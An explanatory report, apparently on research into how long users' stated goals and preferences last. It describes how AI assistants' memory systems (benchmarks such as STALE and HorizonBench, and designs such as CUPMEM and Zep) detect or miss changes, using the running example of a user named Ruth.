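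Parenthood widened the existing gap between the sexes. Men rated career success as more important and family goals as less important than women did, and the difference was larger among parents. But women's ratings of career success and of having children also helped predict whether they would become mothers, while men's ratings did not predict fatherhood. So if a study found that mothers cared less about their careers than other women did, some of the difference would have existed before they had children.

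The widening gap is between mothers and fathers, so it doesn't establish that the average mother wants a promotion less than she used to. Even if it did, many mothers would be exceptions. Ruth's assistant therefore has good reason to doubt the entry after the birth, but little reason to record that she no longer wants a promotion.

Age also matters, because societies expect people to do certain things at certain ages. Buchinger found that goals strongly shaped by these expectations, such as having children or succeeding at work, tended to change in step with the usual tasks of each stage of life. Goals for self-fulfilment, which means different things to different people, did not follow this pattern. An assistant that knows a user's age could therefore guess her career goals slightly better than her goals for self-fulfilment.

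Buchinger also found that adults who had put great weight on having children when young but remained childless had worse mental health in midlife. Letting go of the goal in midlife was good for the well-being of people without children. Buchinger did not study reminders, but an assistant that kept suggesting ways to start a family because of an outdated memory entry could make letting go harder, and so might do more harm than wasting the user's time.

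In *Personal Goals During Emerging Adulthood*, Salmela-Aro, Aunola and Nurmi followed 297 Finnish university students for ten years from their first semester, asking them to name their own goals and examining how these changed with transitions and life events. Over the decade, the students named fewer goals about education, friendship and travel, and more about work, family and health. In a dissertation, Ranta (2015) also found that young Finnish adults' goals matched their circumstances in areas such as work and relationships, both at the time and later. Much of this change is unsurprising, since goals such as passing exams usually end at graduation. An assistant therefore has most reason to doubt a young user's stored goals when the user finishes a course, starts a job or has a child.

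Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014) concluded in *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* that values are stable in midlife. They analysed nine years of annual surveys of 79 American adults, who were about 45 on average at the start. Participants rated nine broad values from 1 to 9 and reported a wide range of good and bad life events. Changes in their values were not related to these events or to their sense of being in a period of transition, and there was no general trend over time.

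This conclusion is uncertain. The correlations of people's values over time were 0.13 to 0.23. If these measure ordinary rank-order stability, they would mean that 54% to 57% of people in the top half stayed there, compared with 50% by chance. But they came from a regression model and may describe only how much of a temporary rise or fall carried over into the next survey. In that case, people's values could still have been stable. A sample of 79 is also too small to detect a modest effect or one that only some events have.

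Still, life events plausibly change goals more than they change values. Ruth could value achievement as much after the birth as before and still stop pursuing the promotion, because she has less time or has found something else to achieve. If so, a memory entry about her values should stay accurate longer than one about her goals.

Stockard and colleagues also discuss Glenn's 1980 suggestion that people seem to become more stable with age because important events become rarer. On this view, a 50-year-old is as capable of changing as a 20-year-old but has fewer occasions to do so. If Glenn is right, an assistant that trusted entries for longer just because the user was older would make its worst mistakes with a user who divorced or lost her job at 50.

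### Specific goals and broad ones

Most of these studies concern goals far broader than the ones people mention to an assistant. Psychologists arrange goals in a hierarchy, with aims that are almost values, such as helping others, near the top and tasks tied to a particular situation near the bottom. Atherton and colleagues contrast a major life goal, such as having a high-status career, with doing well in an exam or applying for an internship. Ruth's marathon is near the bottom of the hierarchy, and her promotion is somewhere in between.

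Specific goals almost certainly change faster than broad ones. Someone who wants a successful career for 20 years will go through many exams, applications and projects in that time. A specific goal less often outlasts the broad goal it serves. Someone who loses interest in her career will usually stop pursuing a promotion too, although she might still want it for the salary. Specific goals are therefore usually no more stable than the broad goals they serve, and even broad goals aren't very stable. Over a single year, 15% to 25% of the Berkeley students in the top half for a broad goal fell into the bottom half.

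It is harder to establish how much faster specific goals change. The Finnish students' lists show which kinds of goal became more or less common, but counting goals by kind can miss much of the turnover. A student who wanted to visit Japan one year and Peru the next would have one travel goal both times, but an assistant that still had the Japan entry would suggest the wrong flights.

New Year's resolutions are specific and have a clear starting date, but the share of people who break them would overstate the share of standing goals that have become stale. Breaking a resolution is a matter of behaviour, and people who do it may still want the same thing as much as ever.

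Some specific goals last. In *Patients’ goals when initiating long-acting injectable buprenorphine treatment for opioid use disorder*, researchers interviewed people receiving a medicine for opioid dependence up to five times. Participants tended to repeat the same or very similar goals. At all five interviews, one participant wanted to travel and reconnect with family. Another said at four interviews that he wanted to be drug-free, even though he had been out of the treatment since the third. Someone who looked only at his treatment record could have thought he had given up.

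These people were dealing with a serious problem, and their goals may have been unusually important to them. They may also have wanted to seem consistent to an interviewer who had asked the same questions before. Still, the study makes it unlikely that being specific is enough to make a goal short-lived. The reason for a goal probably also affects how long it lasts, and an entry such as "User wants to stop drinking" may be worth keeping longer than "User wants to learn the ukulele".

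### Everyday preferences over 13 weeks

The study closest to an assistant's situation is *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 160 people about their everyday preferences seven times over 13 weeks. The survey informed a benchmark that tests whether language models detect changes in a user's preferences. The benchmark needed simulated users whose preferences changed about as often as real people's do.

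At each survey, participants rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale. These ranged from concrete tastes, such as liking spicy food, crowds or hard exercise, to preferences closer to values, such as making personal sacrifices to help others or seeking recognition. Participants also predicted their later ratings.

To study the effect of life events, Li and colleagues asked participants at each survey to describe a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, choose six of their preferences that it might affect, and rate them. Two weeks later, participants reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six again. Li and colleagues counted the event as having changed the person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. They chose this rule because each of their simulated life events changes two to five linked preferences by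 a large amount.

The participants made 960 reports about planned events. In 470 cases the event had happened or was under way and all six ratings were available from both surveys. By the three-point rule, 17.5% of these events changed preferences, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. The result depends heavily on the number of points required:

| Smallest movement that counts | Share of events with two to five such movements | Average number of ratings that moved in those events | Share expected from a simple kind of noise |
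|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.9 | 80% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.0 | 70% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.6 | 17.5% (set to match) |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.6 | 1.6% |

(The last column is a separate rough calculation, explained below.) Life events would seem to change preferences most of the time under a one-point rule and hardly ever under a four-point rule. The rule also excludes events after which all six ratings moved, which probably makes little difference at three points but may leave out many events at one point.

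### How much of the movement is noise

Chance variation in people's answers affects these ratings too. A participant who likes crowds about as much as ever may choose 5 at first and 3 after two weeks, because she is tired or has just been on a packed train. A single rating is especially prone to this because there are no other answers to average it with.

Noise alone could produce the 17.5%. Suppose planned events have no effect, and each rating has a 13% chance of moving by three points or more for no lasting reason. If the six ratings move independently, two to five of them will move that much after about 17.5% of events. A 13% chance would require each rating to vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is a lot on a seven-point scale but not impossible for a single question.

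The last column of the table shows the results of applying the same noise, bell-shaped and equal for everyone, to the other rules. This noise fits the real ratings badly: they moved by one or two points less often than it would produce, and by four points about four times as often. The large movements must therefore be concentrated in certain events or certain people. Real effects would produce this pattern, since one new experience might transform a person's tastes while most leave them unchanged, but so would a few participants who answered carelessly. Li and colleagues used attention checks, which make carelessness less likely but can't rule it out.

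Another calculation suggests that 17.5% is not a rate of lasting change. If a person had one such experience every two weeks, then four or five times a year several of her preferences would shift by three points or more. Few people change that much. Some of the shifts may be real but brief, like a dislike of crowds that fades with the memory of a bad festival.

Comparing planned events that took place with ones that were cancelled would help test whether the events themselves cause the change. If six ratings move as much after a cancelled trip as after one that took place, the trip isn't the cause. Li and colleagues recorded cancellations and delays but excluded those events from their estimate, and they don't report this comparison. It would be imperfect, since people sometimes cancel a trip because they no longer want to go.

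A researcher could also use the dataset to check whether a rating that jumped by three points stayed at its new level or drifted back, because participants kept rating the same event-related preferences in later surveys. Jumps caused by noise would mostly disappear by the next survey. This result would be more useful for an assistant than the 17.5%, since an assistant should rewrite a memory entry only when the change lasts.

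The participants were also unusual. Nearly 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, almost all were under 40, 80% were single and nearly all had a degree. Their planned events had to fit into a two-week window, and the participants picked the preferences that each event was most likely to affect. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a birth or a divorce affects preferences, or of how often an event changes a preference that seems unrelated to it.

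Li and colleagues set the probability that a life event changes a simulated user's preferences at 15%, which is within their confidence interval. That is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs changes frequent enough to test, but an assistant's designer would be wrong to treat it as the chance that a given entry has become stale.

### Interests that people reveal by clicking

Behaviour avoids some of the problems with ratings, because nobody has to place herself on a scale. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, built a benchmark from more than a million records of people liking, watching or skipping posts on social media over 30 days. They examined 1,554 cases in which a user showed a sustained interest in some category of content, and classified how each interest developed:

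| Course of the interest | Share |
|---|---|
| The user kept coming back to it | 77% |
| It faded | 13% |
| It grew into a new focus | 8% |
| It was a short burst | 1% |

Most interests lasted the month, but more than one in eight was fading by the end. (The shares add up to 99%, presumably because of rounding.)

The figure for fading interests is probably too low for individuals. The benchmark's 200 users are artificial, and each one's history is drawn from the pooled records of about ten people with similar interests, which the underlying dataset combines to protect privacy. If one of the ten stopped watching cookery videos, the records of the other nine would hide the change. Jiang and colleagues also removed interests with little evidence behind them, which are often short-lived.

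Clicks are also an imperfect guide to what people want. A user may watch fewer running videos because she has started running, or because the platform shows her fewer of them. Neither would make a saved marathon goal outdated. It would also be wrong to convert 13% a month into a yearly rate of lost interests, because a fading interest isn't necessarily gone and may return with the next season.

### What the measurements support for each kind of entry

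None of these studies tracked specific goals that people had stated to see which ones they still held six months later. Such a study would directly measure how likely a goal is to persist. Companies that run assistants could do this by asking a random sample of users about a random sample of their stored goals. Until someone does, designers have to rely on evidence of uneven quality.

| Kind of entry | Example | Measured rate of change | What is missing |
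|---|---|---|---|
| Broad life goal | Wants a successful career | Correlations of 0.70 to 0.89 over one year and 0.36 to 0.63 over 22 years; average importance falls by 0.08 to 0.40 standard deviations over 22 years | The share of people who drop the goal |
| Broad value | Cares about achievement | No general trend over nine years in midlife | A clear measure of individual change; a sample larger than 79 |
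| Goal tied to a stage of life | Wants to finish a degree | Education, friendship and travel goals become fewer over ten years, and work, family and health goals more numerous | How long each goal lasts |
| Specific project with a date | Is training for a marathon in October | None, but the date sets a limit | How many people give up before the date |
| Standing goal | Wants to eat less meat | None | Any rate that separates giving up the goal from failing to act on it |
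| Goal about a serious personal problem | Wants to be drug-free | Patients mostly repeat the same goals over several interviews | A percentage, and evidence from other groups |
| Everyday preference | Likes crowded places | Two to five of six related ratings move by three points or more after 17.5% of planned events | How much is noise, and how much lasts |
| Interest inferred from behaviour | Watches cookery videos | 13% fading and 8% growing within 30 days | Rates for real individuals, and over longer periods |

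## Why assistants keep acting on goals the user has dropped

Since nobody has measured how long most stored goals last, an assistant has to learn about changes mainly from what the user says later. In June, Ruth asks her assistant how to get a newborn to sleep. Her question is a reason to doubt the entry "User wants to be promoted to manager", but it doesn't mention work or contradict the entry. In tests, most AI systems miss much clearer signs than this.

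### Changes that users never announce

An implicit conflict occurs when something the user says later makes an earlier entry false without explicitly contradicting it. Chao and colleagues built the STALE benchmark to test whether language models detect these conflicts, which they divide into two types. In a Type I conflict, both statements are about the same thing, as when a user says she lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a Type II conflict, a change in one part of the user's life undermines a statement about another part, as when a user who said she cycles to work later mentions breaking her leg.

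The benchmark has 400 scenarios, half of each type. Language models wrote the pairs of statements, and human reviewers checked and edited them. Chao and colleagues then buried each pair in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They asked three questions about each scenario, or 1,200 in all. For the cyclist, the questions would run roughly as follows:

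- *Recognising the change:* does the user still cycle to work?
- *Resisting the old assumption:* since the user enjoys cycling to work, can you recommend a new scenic route?
- *Acting on the change:* how should I get to the office for a meeting tomorrow morning?

Only the last question comes from the user, and it mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg. The table gives the share of questions that some of the systems passed.

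| System | Type I: recognise | Type I: resist | Type I: act | Type II: recognise | Type II: resist | Type II: act | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 69% | 14% | 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 42% | 3.5% | 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 2% | 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem (memory system) | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
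| Mem0 (memory system) | 17% | 1% | 22% | 3.5% | 0% | 6.5% | 8.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing systems, at 55.2%, though CUPMEM, a remedy that Chao and colleagues propose, scored higher. Gemini recognised 92% of the Type I changes when asked directly, but passed only 30% of the questions worded as if the old state still held. For Type II changes, the figures were 69% and 14%.

That fall, the most striking result in STALE, may matter less for goals than it seems to. The misleading questions refer to "the user" in the third person, as if somebody else were asking. In ordinary use, the user herself usually makes the assumption, which is evidence that it is true. If Ruth writes in December, "As I'm going for the manager job, how should I prepare?", she almost certainly still wants the job, and an assistant would be wrong to resist the assumption. The questions about acting on the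 change are closer to how an assistant uses a stored goal, because the user asks for help and the assistant has to work out which goal she has now.

A language model marked the answers. It agreed with human markers on 95.8% of a sample of 240 answers, and when it was wrong, it had usually rejected a good answer. On the questions about acting, it rejected about one in six of the answers that human markers accepted, so the true scores there are probably somewhat higher.

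Chao and colleagues published their results in May 2026, and companies have since released stronger models. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 400 scenarios, giving it only extracts that a search had picked from the history. It scored 39.5% overall. It passed most of the Type I questions about acting (63.5%) and about half of the Type II ones (49%), but only 21.5% of the misleading Type I questions and 12.5% of the misleading Type II ones. These scores aren't comparable with Gemini's, because Gemini had the whole history. In about 42% of the scenarios, the search failed to return both the old statement and the new one, so even a perfect model would have missed some changes.

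### No process marks the old entry

LightMem did best of the existing memory systems on STALE, so Chao and colleagues traced its failures. When new information arrives, LightMem looks up the three most similar entries in its store, and a language model decides whether any of them needs an update. The outdated entry was among the three in 60.5% of cases, but the model marked it for an update in only 3.3% of those cases. LightMem therefore caught about 2% of the changes at this step. Otherwise, the old entry stayed in the store, usually alongside the new one.

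In about 40% of cases, the search did not find the old entry, so the model had nothing to compare the new one with. In most of the others, the model had both statements but detected no conflict. If it was checking for contradictions, that is understandable, since a person can be based in Seattle and also set up utilities in Austin.

LightMem ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model would probably catch more. But the design is common. Mem0 and LangMem, which were tested in a separate benchmark for memory systems, *StaleBench* (2026), also show a model each new statement next to the stored memories that resemble it. LangMem deletes memories only if a developer turns deletion on. *StaleBench* also found that when a smaller model "updated" a memory, it could change the label without rewriting the text.

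Ruth's question about a baby's sleep does not resemble an entry about a promotion, so a system of this kind might never compare the two, and a better model would not fix that.

### Search brings the old entry back

When the store holds both the old and new entries, the search ranks them by similarity to the question. In STALE, LightMem ranked the old entry first for 88% of the questions about recognising the change and 85% of the misleading questions, and ranked the new entry first for only 5% and 8%. This is expected because these questions mention the old state by name.

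On the questions about acting, which don't mention the old goal, LightMem ranked the old entry first only 26% of the time. But even when the new entry was among the 20 it retrieved, LightMem failed 79% of the questions. Better ranking would therefore help, but many of the failures would remain.

One trace that Chao and colleagues published shows both problems. A user had lived in Seattle for several years and then settled in Austin. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the system correctly said they had moved to Austin. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth, and began its reply with advice about Seattle.

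Li and colleagues found a similar weakness with HorizonBench, in which life events change simulated users' preferences. They replaced each user's full history with ten messages chosen by a search. A standard keyword search included the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, compared with the 22.1% expected from picking ten messages at random. A message about a new job or a diagnosis does not mention the preference that the event changes, so a search based on the question tends to miss it.

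All five models tested with search were less accurate than with the full history. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% with keyword search and about 40% with searches that compare meanings. Across the models, 37% to 47% of wrong answers reflected the outdated preference, up from about 30% with the full history.

### The model takes the entry as true

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) studied what models do with an old entry once they have it. The study gave four small versions of Qwen3, an open model, simple tasks such as booking a meeting room, each with three possible answers. When an out-of-date memory was the only information available, the models acted on it 92% to 100% of the time. They had no reason to doubt the memory, so this was not a flaw in their reasoning. But if the earlier stages fail to supply the new information, nothing later is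 likely to prevent the mistake.

When the memory contained both the old value and the current one, the two smaller models followed the old value half the time, while the two larger ones almost never did. Hu and Ramachandran found a different weakness in the larger models when they added a current calendar entry and varied the date on the old note. The larger models ignored the note if it looked older than the calendar entry, but relied on it much more often if it seemed even one day newer. In the most misleading version, the largest model followed the old note every time because it read the dates correctly.

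This matters for assistants that rewrite their memories in the background. Suppose a system restates Ruth's promotion entry in November and stamps it with the November date, although she last mentioned the promotion in January. A model that sensibly prefers recent information would then trust the entry more than it should. (The largest of these models is far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, which may be harder to fool.)

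A model that reads the whole history has no separate store to go out of date, but it also does not seem to revise its picture of the user as it reads. Chao and colleagues studied two Qwen models by measuring attention, which is how strongly a model draws on one part of a text while it processes another. The models drew on both the old and the new conversations when processing the final question, but drew very little on the old conversation when processing the new one. They seem to choose between the two only when they reach the question. If so, the wording of the question can influence the choice, which would fit the poor scores on misleading questions. However, attention is only a rough guide to how a model reaches an answer, and each group in the analysis had at most 20 examples.

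### Preferences that change after a life event

STALE mostly tests facts and circumstances. HorizonBench tests preferences, which are closer to goals. It has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. In one example, a restaurant owner going through a break-up likes emotional support in the form of stories. Several life events later, she prefers step-by-step plans. She then asks for a confidence boost because she is nervous about a radio debate. The model must choose among five replies, one of which is a plan and another a story.

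Li and colleagues tested 25 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When a preference had changed, the outdated option accounted for an average of 29.2% of the wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. All 25 models exceeded 25%.

The excess is small and comes from a minority of the questions. Three different language models wrote the questions and the users' histories, and the results depend on which one did:

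| Model that wrote the questions | Questions | Outdated option as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% |

In the largest set, the outdated option was chosen no more often than the other wrong answers. It made up 48% to 59% of the errors in other versions of the test, including one with shorter histories, but at least two of those versions used only o3's questions. The 25% baseline also assumes that all four wrong options are equally plausible. The outdated option describes something the simulated user once liked, while a language model invented the others to contrast with the right answer. The outdated option may therefore fit the user's character better, and a model could choose it without being mistaken about what changed.

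The 25 models tested on HorizonBench scored only slightly lower on changed preferences (25.1%) than on unchanged ones (27.9%). Every model showed a gap in this direction, so it is probably real, but most of the benchmark's difficulty does not come from preferences changing.

Much of the difficulty comes from how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They kept only those that five models all got wrong without the full history, which was 9.4% of the candidates. This stops models from guessing the answer from the options, but it also leaves questions whose right answers look unlikely, so a model can score below chance. When only three of the five models had to fail, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. A score of 52.8% therefore does not mean that an assistant would misjudge nearly half of a real user's preferences.

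### One sentence stating the change

Li and colleagues ran a matched-evidence test on two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to find out whether models overlook the evidence of a change or fail to understand it. They took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut each history down to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. This shortened a typical history from 117,000 tokens to about 5,300. They then added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference outright.

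| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27% | 58% |
| Relevant conversations, with the change stated | 49% | 69% |

Neither model did better with the short version of the history, which should have helped if they were losing the evidence in the long one. The added sentence raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the models had the evidence but failed to infer the change from it.

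The control tests support this conclusion more firmly for GPT-6 Astra than for Gemini 4 Argon. When the added sentence was only about the user clearing out her email inbox, GPT-6 Astra's score hardly changed. Gemini 4 Argon's rose by 4.6 points, nearly half of what it gained from the real sentence, although this rise could be due to chance. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it added 16.9 points for GPT-6 Astra and 6.7 for Gemini 4 Argon, though Gemini 4 Argon's gain could again be due to chance.

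On the full histories, Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5%. Gemini 4 Argon's score suggests that the newest models have passed the earlier best of 52.8%, though the sample is small. GPT-6 Astra's score suggests that being a strong model in general isn't enough to do well on this task.

Li and colleagues also had both models write notes on the relevant conversations and then answer from those notes. They told the models to record any preference that had changed and why, but the models' scores fell to 21.5% and 42%. An assistant that summarises conversations this way may lose the evidence that a preference changed before the user asks a question.

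Stating the change did not solve the problem, either. GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after reading the new preference in plain words, and it chose the old preference in about a quarter of all cases. Sun and He found much the same when they adapted 120 HorizonBench questions so that the model wrote its own reply. Its memory listed each preference before and after the life event that changed it, but 29% of the replies fitted the old preference and only 31% fitted the current one. Writing replies may be harder than choosing among them, because a model can write in its usual style without mentioning any preference.

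Tests of agents that carry out tasks gave similar results. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordering deliveries and booking travel for 56 simulated users whose preferences appeared, changed and lapsed over time. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded about 50% of the time with the full history, 45% with a memory it managed itself, and 43% with a memory searched by similarity. Even when given the users' true preferences, the best model families succeeded only 51% to 53% of the time. Agents therefore need up-to-date memory to serve users well, but they would still make many mistakes with it.

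### Concluding too much from a life event

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake of dropping a goal that the user still has. STALE cannot detect this, because the old statement is no longer true in any of its scenarios. A system that answered every question about recognising a change with "that may no longer be the case" would get full marks on those questions, but it would be frustrating to use.

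The facts in STALE also go out of date more clearly than goals do. Someone who has moved to Austin no longer lives in Seattle, but a new parent may want a promotion as much as ever. Even some of the factual scenarios require a bold inference. In one, a user who had got used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in her boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The expected conclusion is that she no longer lives in Portland, though she could be on holiday in Arizona.

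In HorizonBench, a language model wrote each life event together with the new preferences that were supposed to follow from it, so the right answer depends on what that model generated. In the restaurant owner's story, a fire and the rebuilding change the tone she likes from serene to joyful, but another writer could have had her want more serenity instead.

Li and colleagues checked whether people would draw the same conclusions as the generator. For 60 changed preferences, they showed three annotators the user's profile, the old preference and what the user had said about the life event, then asked which of five values described the user afterwards. A majority chose the generator's value for 86.7% of the preferences, and all three did for 70%. For the 36 preferences where the event was the only evidence of a change, a majority chose the generator's value 83.3% of the time.

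The questions are therefore not arbitrary, and models that score 27% fail to make inferences that most people make. But the annotators' agreement shows only that people share expectations about how such events affect someone, and there was no real user to check those expectations against. The annotators also had an easier task than an assistant does, because they knew which preference to consider and had only five values to choose from.

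Shared expectations about how life events change preferences are a poor guide if most events leave most preferences unchanged, as Li and colleagues' survey of real people suggested. Suppose a life event makes 15 out of 100 related entries outdated, and an assistant notices 85% of the real changes but also sees a change in 20% of the entries that still hold. It will correctly drop about 13 entries and wrongly drop 17. More than half of the entries it drops will still be true, even though it is right about most of the outdated entries and most of the current ones.

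Ruth's promotion is the kind of entry such an assistant would get wrong. Many people expect a new mother to care less about her career, and a language model has probably learned this from what people write. The German survey data gave little reason to assume it of any particular mother. If the assistant deleted the entry, it would stop mentioning management courses and openings, and Ruth would have no way of noticing the omission. If it kept an outdated entry, she would at least see the unwanted suggestions and could correct them.

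Sun and He measured this kind of error on 277 constructed cases, 237 of which contained no conflict. An early version of their checking system caught 97.5% of the real changes, but it also marked valid memories as outdated in 5% to 58% of cases, depending on the type. A later version cut the false alarms to between 0% and 5% and still caught 87.5% of the changes. A system can therefore avoid most false alarms and still catch most changes, at least when the cases have clear answers. But what a new parent has said often doesn't make clear whether she still wants a promotion.

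Overwriting an entry also makes a mistake hard to undo. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "state collapse" for when a memory keeps only the latest state and loses an earlier one that still applies in some circumstances. The cyclist's leg will heal, and the Berkeley students' ratings suggested that some people return to goals they had moved away from.

Two statements that seem to conflict may also both be true in different settings. Ruth might ask her assistant not to bring up work while she is on leave and still want to be a manager when she goes back. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, found that a memory kept in files helped assistants keep up with changes in a user's preferences over time, but did not help them tell her work preferences from her personal ones. They applied preferences stated in one setting to the other.

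## Revising stored goals from what the user says later

Most memory systems would probably not connect Ruth's question about a newborn's sleep to her entries about the promotion and the marathon. Chao and colleagues built a prototype memory system, CUPMEM, that looks for such connections.

### How CUPMEM revises an entry

CUPMEM sorts information about a user into ten areas of life, such as health, work, and family and caregiving. These areas contain 33 slots. Some slots normally hold one value, such as the user's home city, and others can hold several, such as short-term goals. CUPMEM marks each entry active or stale and stores it with a date and the user's words that support it.

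After each conversation, the system goes through the first four of these steps. The fifth comes when the user asks something.

1. *Extract the change.* A language model picks out statements about the user's present situation. It turns each into a proposed update, with a slot, a confidence score and a note of whether the user said it or the model inferred it. It records the new situation instead of the event, so "I had a baby last week" would become something like "is caring for a newborn".
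2. *Update the same slot.* The system adds the new information, refines or replaces what is there, or does nothing.
3. *Find other entries that the change may affect.* The system searches the areas the news directly concerns, then other areas that common sense suggests, and finally a limited number of entries from elsewhere. A broken leg can therefore lead it to an entry about cycling to work, even though the two have no words in common.
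4. *Judge each old entry.* A language model decides whether to keep the entry, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the matter unknown. "Unknown" means that the old entry is no longer safe to assume but nothing reliable can replace it yet. CUPMEM archives stale entries and does not delete them.
5. *Answer from authorised entries only.* The system works out what the question assumes and checks whether that still holds. Active entries can support the reply, and stale ones serve only as history.

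Ruth's question would produce the update "is caring for a newborn", which CUPMEM should label as an inference, because she might be looking after her sister's baby. A new caring responsibility plausibly affects health, work and goals, so the search should reach all three of her January entries. Chao and colleagues did not test this case, but sensible verdicts would be:

| Entry | What the birth suggests | Sensible verdict |
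|---|---|---|
| Avoids peanuts because of an allergy | Nothing | Keep |
| Wants to run a marathon in October | She may have planned the race as her return to running, but a training plan from January could now be unsafe | Unknown |
| Wants to be promoted to manager | She may want it more, less or as much as before | Keep |

If the assistant marked the promotion "unknown" as well, it would stop treating the promotion as a goal unless it also asked Ruth. That caution is worthwhile for the marathon, because bad training advice could injure her.

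Goals are harder to revise than facts. In a slot with one value, such as the home city, a new value replaces the old one. But if Ruth says she wants to work part-time, she may still want to be a manager. When a slot holds several goals, the model has to judge whether the new goal rules out the old one. CUPMEM's list has three slots for weather and the environment, one for short-term goals and none specifically for long-term goals. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list limits what the system can handle.

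### What CUPMEM gains on STALE

CUPMEM raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, the small model it runs on, from 8.7% to 68.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring model without a memory system, scored 55.2%.

| System | Type I: recognise | Type I: resist | Type I: act | Type II: recognise | Type II: resist | Type II: act | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 30% | 0% | 11% | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
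| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% | 78% | 32% | 89% | 75% | 43% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 92% | 30% | 71% | 69% | 14% | 55% | 55.2% |

CUPMEM is much weaker on the questions about acting, which contain no hint that anything has changed. It passed 32% of these for Type I changes and 43% for Type II, while Gemini passed 71% and 55%. CUPMEM leads Gemini overall only because of the misleading questions, which matter less for stored goals than the others. Without them, Gemini would average about 72% and CUPMEM about 64%.

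The weakness probably comes from the fifth step. CUPMEM can check the assumption in a misleading question against its store, but "How should I get to the office tomorrow?" assumes nothing about bicycles, so the system has to infer that the broken leg matters. The small model that writes the reply may also contribute to the weakness. Chao and colleagues did not run CUPMEM on a stronger model, so it is unknown how much of Gemini's advantage here would remain if they had.

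The improvement is still large for a model that could barely do the task alone. CUPMEM cost about 37 cents per 50-conversation history, compared with 2 cents for LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems. The scores also don't measure how often CUPMEM would retire a goal that the user still has.

### When a goal was held and when the assistant learned of it

Suppose Ruth says in December that she gave up on becoming a manager in September. An assistant could delete the promotion entry, or it could keep the entry and record when the goal ended. Zep, a commercial memory service for AI agents, takes the second approach. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe a store with two timelines, a design known as bitemporal. *Valid time* is when a fact was true in the world, and *transaction time* is when the database stored or changed it, as *A Graph-Native Bitemporal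 Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) defines the terms. Zep keeps a start and an end on each timeline:

| Zep's date | What it records | Ruth's promotion entry |
|---|---|---|
| valid_at | When the fact became true, as far as Zep can tell | January |
| invalid_at | When it stopped being true | September |
| created_at | When Zep stored it | January |
| expired_at | When Zep marked it as no longer valid | December |

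With these dates, the assistant can work out that its career advice between September and December served a goal Ruth had already dropped. The dates also help when a background process restates an old entry. created_at could change while valid_at stayed at January, so a model given both dates would not treat an old wish as a new one.

Zep uses a language model to compare each new fact with related ones already in the store. If a new fact contradicts an old one and the two overlap in time, Zep marks the old fact as ending when the new one began. The *Facts* page of Zep's documentation gives the example of Kendra, who loves Adidas shoes until a pair breaks and she says she prefers Puma. Zep adds the new preference and tries to mark the old one as ended.

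These dates are estimates. If a user doesn't say when a change happened, Zep uses the date of the conversation, though the user may have lost interest months earlier. According to Zep's documentation, the dates do not establish that a fact is true.

Zep gives the model these dates as a range beside each fact, ending in "present" if no end date is known. In November the promotion entry would read roughly "Ruth wants to be promoted to manager (January – present)". "Present" means only that Zep has found no contradiction, but a model could easily take it as confirmation that Ruth still wants the promotion. A separate date for when she last expressed the goal would prevent this misunderstanding.

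According to Zep's *More accurate fact validity dates*, Zep now treats a plan or promise as valid from when the user stated it. It used to date some of them in the future. A soft deadline also no longer ends a fact. Both changes suit goals. If Ruth says in January that she hopes to be a manager by the summer, she already has the goal in January, and she may well still have it in September.

Good records do not help if the system fails to detect the change. Chao and colleagues ran Zep on GPT-4o-mini, and it scored 6.0% on STALE, below the 8.7% that GPT-4o-mini scored alone. Zep looks for contradictions among related facts, so, like other systems, it has trouble with changes that users never announce.

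### Keeping the old entry out of the way

The simplest alternative to end dates is to overwrite the old entry. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), an evaluation of memory in agents that use software tools, provisionally recommends overwriting for facts that people revise, such as addresses and schedules. When a search returned both the old value and the new one, agents sometimes averaged them, asked which was right or picked the old one. Summaries worked well when facts changed because the model rewrote them after every task.

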